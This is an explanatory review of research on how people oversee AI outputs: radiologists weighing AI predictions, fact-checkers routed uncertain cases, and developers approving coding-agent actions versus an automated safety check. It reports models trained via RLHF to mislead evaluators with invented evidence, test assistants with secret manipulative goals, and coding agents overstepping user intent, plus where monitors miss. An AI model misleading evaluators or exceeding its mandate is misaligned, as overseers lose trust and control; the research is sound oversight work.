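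In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, so the task resembled their ordinary job. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various abnormalities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both.

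The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that gave a probability for each abnormality without access to the patient's history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists from another hospital.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did reduce their average error by 4%.

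The average stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when it was unsure. Its predictions also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been uncertain and reduced it among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who combines evidence correctly never does worse, on average, with more of it, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly.

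Simple distrust of the AI is an unlikely explanation. Before starting, the radiologists had read about its accuracy and seen its output for 50 example patients, and in a survey at the end only 16% called it inaccurate.

### Counting the AI too little, and counting the same shadow twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. The rule that best described how they combined the two was:

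log odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × log odds of own view + 0.26 × log strength of the AI's evidence

Odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction, taken alone, changes the odds from those for a typical patient. With two separate pieces of evidence, both weights should be 1. (The 0.26 is on a different scale from the weight on advice in the estimation experiments.)

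Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia (odds of 1 to 9). A radiologist estimates one patient's chance at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) because of a fever and a cough. The AI also estimates 50%, using only the X-ray. The two estimates use different evidence, and each raises the odds ninefold, so together they justify odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, it multiplies the odds by 1.8 (9 to the power 0.26) instead of 9, and the radiologist's final estimate is 64%.

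Now suppose the radiologist reached 50% because of a faint shadow on the X-ray, and the AI reached 50% by reacting to the same shadow. The AI added nothing, so the radiologist should stay at 50%. But the radiologists in the experiment treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they had already seen. A radiologist who does that counts the shadow twice and again ends up at 64%.

| Radiologist's own view | AI's prediction | Correct conclusion | Response under the estimated rule |
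|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, from the symptoms | 50%, from the image | 90% | 64% |
| 50%, from a shadow | 50%, from the same shadow | 50% | 64% |
| 50%, from a shadow | 30%, from the same shadow | Below 50% | 59% |

The radiologist in the last row should become more doubtful of pneumonia, because a competent AI has examined the same shadow and found it less convincing. Instead, the radiologist becomes more confident, because the AI's prediction of 30% is well above the usual 10% and so looks like evidence of pneumonia on its own. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap would shift a radiologist's judgment in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those assessments the AI's predictions did make radiologists less accurate.

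The two mistakes partly offset each other. A radiologist who gave the AI full weight but still ignored the overlap would arrive at 90% in the second row, a far worse error than 64%. Urging radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore help some patients and harm others.

Agarwal and colleagues inferred this account from the radiologists' answers, in an analysis they had not registered in advance. The main evidence for it is that a model in which radiologists only give the AI's predictions low weight predicts improvement everywhere, while a model that adds double counting also reproduces the harm from uncertain predictions. The low weight doesn't prove algorithm aversion, since these radiologists may discount all advice, as Logg's national security professionals did.

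Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, their best plan would involve a radiologist in only 51% of cases, usually without showing them the AI's prediction. The calculation covers one abnormality at a time and assumes that radiologists would read just as well if they knew they were getting the cases that were difficult for the AI. The plan would also largely eliminate human review of the AI, since radiologists cannot check predictions they do not see.

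### Wrong categories and missing marks on mammograms

The chest X-ray experiment used whatever predictions the AI produced, while *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) controlled when the advice was wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

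| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to read a mammogram correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even they got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The three experience groups performed almost identically when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that judged its radiologists only while the software was working well would conclude that experience made hardly any difference.

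These figures do not show how often radiologists accept errors in a clinic, because no patient's treatment depended on the ratings and suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in the main part of the test, far more often than with systems in use. The high error rate may not have exaggerated the problem, since the research on steady automation suggests that people are less prepared for errors when they are rare. The figures also compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion, so some of the gap reflects the help that right suggestions gave.

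In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The researchers chose the set to include 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 women without cancer whose images it marked.

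On the 14 cancers the tool missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, or from about ten cancers to five or six. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers attribute the drop to readers searching less when the tool had not highlighted the right place. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images with the tool (0.44, compared with 0.47 unaided).

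On the 14 false alarms, readers correctly cleared 39% of the women with the tool and 21% without it. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on a normal mammogram when reading alone. Only two did so with the tool, even though it had also wrongly marked that image.

Both results could also have arisen because readers became more reluctant to recall women in the second round, when everyone used the tool. That would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, as the study found. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against this, because readers' gaze changed only on images where the tool was wrong. But with ten readers and such small differences in gaze, the study cannot show how much of the fall came from less searching.

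Although wrong AI advice can mislead radiologists, screening with AI is not necessarily worse overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading work by 44%. Harm from missed tumours would show up as more cancers appearing between screening rounds, but these were no more common with AI support.

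### Language-model advice with deliberate errors

Radiologists can easily compare a category or a mark on an image with the image, but when a language model gives a physician a diagnosis with reasons, checking it takes much the same work as making the diagnosis.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For 22 of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers for the diagnoses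 considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| | Advice without added errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

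The course therefore did not make these doctors safe from bad advice. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it is unknown whether the course helped at all. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly or much worse. GPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less here than it would in a test of the model's own accuracy, because the researchers chose the errors.

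The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. A doctor who ignored a flawed recommendation would still tend to score lower than one who received a good one. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals did worse with incorrect AI recommendations than with none, which suggests that bad advice can harm performance.

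Physicians can fail to benefit from good AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians wrote poor prompts and that others dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial tested neither explanation. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI also did no better than the AI alone.

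The tendency to follow bad advice may not be specific to machines. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Physicians do not always adopt what a model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared doctors' clinical notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. This result does not show whether they would have noticed a serious error.

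### How one doctor can make both mistakes

How often a doctor follows the AI is separate from how well the doctor can tell its good advice from its bad, as it was for Anna, Boris and Clara. Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about 100 patients, and the AI is right about 70 of them. A radiologist who gives way in half of the disagreements, without knowing when the AI is right, defers too little to a system that is usually right and rejects 35 correct findings, but still accepts 15 wrong ones.

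Radiologists can also give too little weight to one kind of AI output and too much to another. The mammography readers in Taib's study seem to have relied too heavily on the absence of a mark. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a Swedish trial of nearly 55,000 women, ScreenTrustCAD, which suggests that radiologists give marks too little weight. In the trial, radiologists met to discuss the mammograms that an AI tool or a radiologist had flagged, and decided whom to recall for further tests. They recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Among the women they recalled, 22% of the first group had cancer, compared with 3.4% of the second.

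The AI's flags led to more detected cancers than a single radiologist's flags, even though the radiologists recalled fewer of the women it flagged. For every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, they recalled 46 and found about 10 cancers, compared with 142 recalls and about 5 cancers for every 1,000 women flagged by only one radiologist. The high cancer rate among the AI-flagged recalls therefore probably doesn't just reflect the radiologists picking out the most obvious cases. They appear to have set a much higher bar for recalling women flagged by the AI than women flagged by a colleague.

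The researchers caution that this may not be mistrust, since the AI may react to signs that a radiologist can barely see. If so, the radiologists were relying on what they saw, as they should when the AI is wrong. Only longer follow-up of the women they did not recall will show how many cancers they missed.

A busy radiologist can easily discount a mark or trust the absence of one. A mark gives the radiologist a specific place to check and a finding to disagree with, but an image without marks gives no particular place to check. In Meyer's terms, compliance with these tools (acting on their marks) may be too low and reliance on them (trusting the absence of marks) too high.

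The mistakes an AI finding can cause depend on whether the reader sees it before or after examining the image. A finding shown first can change where the reader looks or whether they keep looking, while one shown afterwards can only change a judgment they have already made. Examining the image first should therefore protect best against overlooking abnormalities the AI failed to mark, since the reader has searched the image before learning that the tool found nothing.

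Reading the images before seeing the AI's rating may protect radiologists much less when the AI gives a wrong category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study in Milan in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed a wrong rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they made their own reading first, they abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

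The two figures are not quite comparable, because some radiologists who saw the rating first might have chosen the wrong category anyway. Still, a third of the readings changed for the worse after the radiologist had already got the answer right, so committing to a judgment first does not guarantee keeping it. Both rates roughly halved when radiologists saw coloured maps of the areas that had influenced the AI, but they always used the maps in the last of three sessions, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

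### Losing the skill needed to catch errors

Reviewers must be able to do the work themselves to catch an AI's mistakes, and routine use of AI may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI tools can highlight adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without the tool. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 later procedures.

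The researchers did not assign anyone at random, so the patients whom doctors examined without the tool after its arrival may have differed from the earlier ones. Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. The association remained after a statistical adjustment for some differences between patients, but the adjustment could not rule these explanations out. The study also cannot show whether the doctors had lost skill or had only become less attentive when the tool was off, or whether the decline would last.

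AI may still be a net benefit for the patient. In a 685-person randomised trial that Sánchez cites, a detection tool raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss matters when the tool is unavailable or misses something. If the Polish result holds up, a hospital that measured its doctors' catch rate before introducing a tool could not assume the rate would be the same a few months later.

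## Raters checking the factual accuracy of AI answers

Agarwal and colleagues proposed, but did not test, dividing most chest X-rays between the AI and radiologists working without it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a similar division in fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they describe the study as work on amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that outperform human experts.

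The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority rating as correct. An AI checker and paid online raters then judged the same sentences. The raters could search the web but were not selected for skill at fact-checking.

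The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict, so if 30 out of 40 runs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.75. With only two possible verdicts, the score could not fall below 0.5.

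### Giving people the sentences the AI is unsure about

The checker was more accurate overall than the raters, even when the researchers combined several raters' answers by majority vote. But it did much worse when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Jain and colleagues therefore used the majority vote for those sentences and the checker's verdict for the rest.

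| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with unaided raters deciding when confidence was 0.62 or lower | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters who saw the checker's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The gain from routing depends only on the sentences that change hands:

gain in accuracy = share of sentences sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

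Here the gain is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. It is small because people receive so few of the cases. People who are worse than an AI overall can still improve the result if they are better than it on the cases they receive.

Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably inflated the result a little. However, a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain did not depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

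Routing does not catch errors the checker makes confidently. The accuracy figures imply that the checker gave about 236 wrong verdicts, about 111 of them on the 280 sentences sent to raters. The other 125 or so, more than half, became final without anyone looking at them.

### Quotations help more safely than verdicts

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the checker's output could help raters judge the sentences the checker was unsure about. They divided raters into ten groups of about 70. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the output. In the "debate" version, raters saw one argument for rating the sentence accurate and one for rating it inaccurate.

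| What raters saw | Effect when the checker's verdict was right | Effect when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Quotations and reasoning | More accurate | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence score | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict | More accurate | No clear change |
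| Verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw reasoning or a verdict on its own also did somewhat worse than unaided raters on sentences the checker got wrong, but those differences could be due to chance. Raters who saw search results and quotations did slightly better than unaided raters even on those sentences.

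Catch rates show the difference more clearly. Here, a rater counts as rejecting the checker's verdict whenever the rater disagrees with it, even without having seen it. The figures below come from the accuracies that Jain and colleagues report, except the 45%, which is estimated from that group's overall accuracy.

| What raters saw | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
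| Nothing from the checker | 61.5% | 28.7% | 0.85 |
| Search results and quotations | 64.0% | 20.7% | 1.18 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | about 45% | 14% | 0.95 |

Seeing the checker's reasoning and verdicts made raters much more willing to agree with it, but hardly any better at telling when it was right. They rejected fewer correct verdicts but accepted more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Seeing quotations did improve their ability to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones.

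A likely reason is that a quotation can be useful even when the checker draws the wrong conclusion from it. A program confirmed that the quotations matched the web pages word for word, so raters could weigh them without trusting the checker's judgment. A written explanation, by contrast, leads the reader towards its conclusion, and if the checker misread a source, its explanation repeated the misreading.

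This experiment provides strong evidence that combining reasoning with verdicts does harm, but weaker evidence that quotations help. Raters with quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters. Even if none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would produce a difference this strong. Quotations also did not clearly beat most of the other kinds of help in overall accuracy.

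*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found similar results when it compared ways of helping people check AI answers against a document. AI-written explanations made people rely more on the answers and notice fewer wrong ones. Retrieved passages balanced speed and accuracy well on simple checks. For more complex checks, the study suggests that giving people the whole document may work better, presumably because a passage can omit something important.

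Evidence also helps only if people read it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, notes that few participants in earlier studies opened the sources behind an AI's answer. Jain and colleagues put the quotations on the rater's screen, which probably helped more than providing links.

Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right. Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts still did worse on the cases it got wrong than unaided raters with the same offer.

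### Practised raters no longer benefit

The highest figure, 91.3%, came from an extra round in which raters saw search results and quotations. Anyone from the earlier rounds could take part, and no unaided group worked at the same time for comparison, so some of the two-point improvement over unaided routing may have come from practice.

Results from a later round support this explanation. Unaided raters from the same pool were 82.7% accurate on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 uncertain sentences they were 74.1% accurate, almost the same as the 75.1% that individual raters scored with quotations in the extra round.

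Quotations now made no detectable difference. With routing and majority votes, accuracy was 90.3% for unaided raters and 90.5% for raters with quotations. Showing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, reduced individual raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

A review tool may help a beginner who searches poorly but add little to what a practised rater would find alone, and its wrong verdicts can still mislead the practised rater. But the researchers did not randomly assign practice, and weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds. An organisation that tests a review tool on new staff should still test it again once they know the job.

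### Confidence scores fail on deceptive behaviour

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on a wider range of tasks. The questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts, puzzles and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and the people were online workers with experience evaluating AI.

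On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study was far too small to show whether that gain was real. On factual questions that required searching, routing gained 1.6 points, the same as in the DeepMind study, but this was only three questions out of 180.

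People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The AI's confidence was too poor a guide to identify them. For judging whether an assistant was behaving suspiciously, the AI's confidence was useless, because it was about as confident when wrong as when right.

That is a serious weakness for oversight, because people could contribute to these tasks. In one set of conversations, an assistant posing as a tutor had a secret goal, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link. People were better at noticing manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards someone's email address, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. Sending people only the low-confidence cases would not reliably have given them the ones they could get right.

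Xu and colleagues also tested a form of help on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low. Participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| | Unaided | With the AI's two likeliest answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer was right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| AI's main answer was wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (not significant) |

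When the AI's main answer was wrong, participants still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, presumably because the other suggestion was sometimes correct. The rest were over-acceptances, which made up just under half of all participants' answers when the main answer was wrong.

Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. However, participants did no worse than unaided people on the questions the AI got wrong, whereas the DeepMind raters did worse when they saw reasoning and verdicts. A list of likely answers helps more when it contains the right one. The suggestions did little to help people correct the AI, but the result doesn't show that they made people worse at it.

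Another method was to break each question into smaller ones and have people answer only those the AI was unsure about. This seemed to help with factual questions that required several searches. It failed on all 17 conversations that might involve deception, although unaided people had judged 9 of them correctly. In one, a tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link, but the AI produced ten subtasks about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An AI that chooses what people check can therefore omit the most important question.

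### Extra work and attitudes to AI

People may also accept an AI's answer because rejecting it takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves. Each person checked ten figures. The analysis covered the last seven, four of which were wrong.

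Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other participants, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to mark a figure as wrong, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. Requiring corrections did not clearly make decisions worse overall, but it would do more harm than good where a missed error is much more harmful than a needless rejection.

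Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the reporting rules, they caught only 31%. People can easily compare a number with a table, but if they don't know the subject, they often cannot judge whether it is the right number to report.

Three wrong suggestions at the start did not change how Beck's participants handled the later ones. The participants apparently received no feedback and may not have noticed all the early errors, whereas the students in the spacecraft experiment found out about the aid's early failure.

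People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Their advantage in overall accuracy may depend on the high error rate. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and rejects 40% of correct suggestions, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 30%. When four out of seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is slightly more accurate (66% compared with 64%). When only 5% are wrong, the enthusiast is much more accurate (69.5% compared with 60.5%), although the sceptic still catches more errors.

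### Errors that sound right

Training a model to win people's approval can make its errors harder to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict such ratings, and then adjust the first model so that the second predicts high ratings for its answers. If raters sometimes approve convincing mistakes, the training can reward those mistakes.

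Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. For the questions, the researchers used a scoring model, either built for the task or based on general ratings of chatbots. For the programs, they used two simple tests in place of human approval.

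| What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story answers, by the task-specific scoring model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story answers, by the general scoring model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, by two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly improved the models' accuracy. Their wrong answers about the stories became more consistent and cited more believable evidence, some of it invented. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers about the stories both before and after the training, so they did not become lazier.

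Later work casts doubt on the claim that ordinary training causes this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scoring model did not see the story at all. The model being trained could therefore still learn to sound right, but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

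When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and made other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only the general scoring model and did not repeat the human evaluations. The missing text does not explain everything, because when they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. They still accept that optimising for human approval can reward misleading answers, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

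The criticism concerns how the persuasive answers arose and largely doesn't affect the evidence about the people who judged them. Evaluators could look at the stories, but these averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), far more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. They often had to judge an argument without checking it against the whole text. A program like the one in the DeepMind study could have caught invented quotations by comparing them with the story, but not genuine quotations chosen to support the wrong answer.

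## Developers approving and checking the work of coding agents

The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues judged one finished program at a time. A developer with a coding agent has more to watch, because the agent also reads and edits files, runs commands on the developer's computer, tests the result and tries again. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the coding agent it sells. Each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

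Developers approve individual actions, such as running a command, while a coding agent is working, and they check the finished code. Checking the code cannot replace approving the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about approving coding agents' actions and reviewing their code. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who did not. The survey cannot explain why, but people who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without a close look.

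### Permission prompts and plans

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

We can learn little from the 97% alone about how carefully people read the requests, just as we could learn little about Anna, Boris and Clara from the approval rate. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for routine commands, but thinks such a high rate suggests that many users click without reading.

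The rejected plans show that the same users push back on some things, but they may reject a sound plan because they want something different. They can also judge plans more easily than commands. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who has asked for a new login page can see that a plan leaves out password resets, but to judge a command, they need to know what it will do to their computer.

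A coding agent's approval request often doesn't show developers what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command to run a setup script, which looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains. In 105 of the 290 incident reports the paper examines, problems with user review contributed to the incident. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do to their files (a few reports involved both). These figures do not show how often approving a request without reading it leads to harm, because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong.

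By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the prompts asking them to approve the agent's actions, or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and surveyed another 115. Their decisions about an agent's actions depended on how risky the action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and whether the agent could do damage where it was working. Time pressure also affected how closely they looked. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, since a user who keeps approving the same request may only be tired of being asked.

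### One dangerous command among the prompts

To find out how many harmful commands people stop, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permissions.

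Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). An automated check, which uses a language model to review each action and block harmful ones, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
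| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers added so little partly because they did worse on the 116 commands the check missed. They stopped only 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands the check stopped. If their catches had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the commands the check missed seem to have looked harmless to the testers too.

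Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more other requests compared with about 17% early on, while the check's catch rate stayed the same. A long run of harmless requests probably made them less attentive. However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

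The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because the code was not theirs and they would face no consequences for a mistake. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the experiment cannot show whether a few people are reliably good at this task, as a few of the bail judges were at theirs.

A more serious gap is that the experiment did not compare how often people and the check blocked harmless commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier engineering post from Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, provides part of the missing comparison. The version of the check tested there wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

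Even a false rejection rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, out of 10,000 actions the check would block about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. These mistaken blocks do little harm as long as the agent can find another way to do the job, which Anthropic says it usually can.

The testers' false rejection rate is unknown. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands, the share of all requests that real users reject, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.78, close to the 0.85 of the unaided fact-checkers in the DeepMind study. At that sensitivity, they would have to reject about 22% of harmless commands to stop half of the dangerous ones. Few developers would put up with that when an agent asks for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

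### Where the user knows more than the check

The automated check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that the agent cannot use them to get a command approved. Human fact-checkers had a similar problem when they saw an AI's reasoning together with its verdict.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not asked it to overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so they should be better than the check at judging this. The paid testers had little of this advantage because the study had set their task. Some of the 52 overreaching actions were in the collection because an employee had refused them, so people at work do stop some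 of these actions.

Evidence from real use also favours the check, but less clearly than the experiment does. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. But users chose which to use, and if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, this gap could appear even if the check were no better than the users at preventing harm.

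Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Some participants wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do, and these rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving approval to a model.

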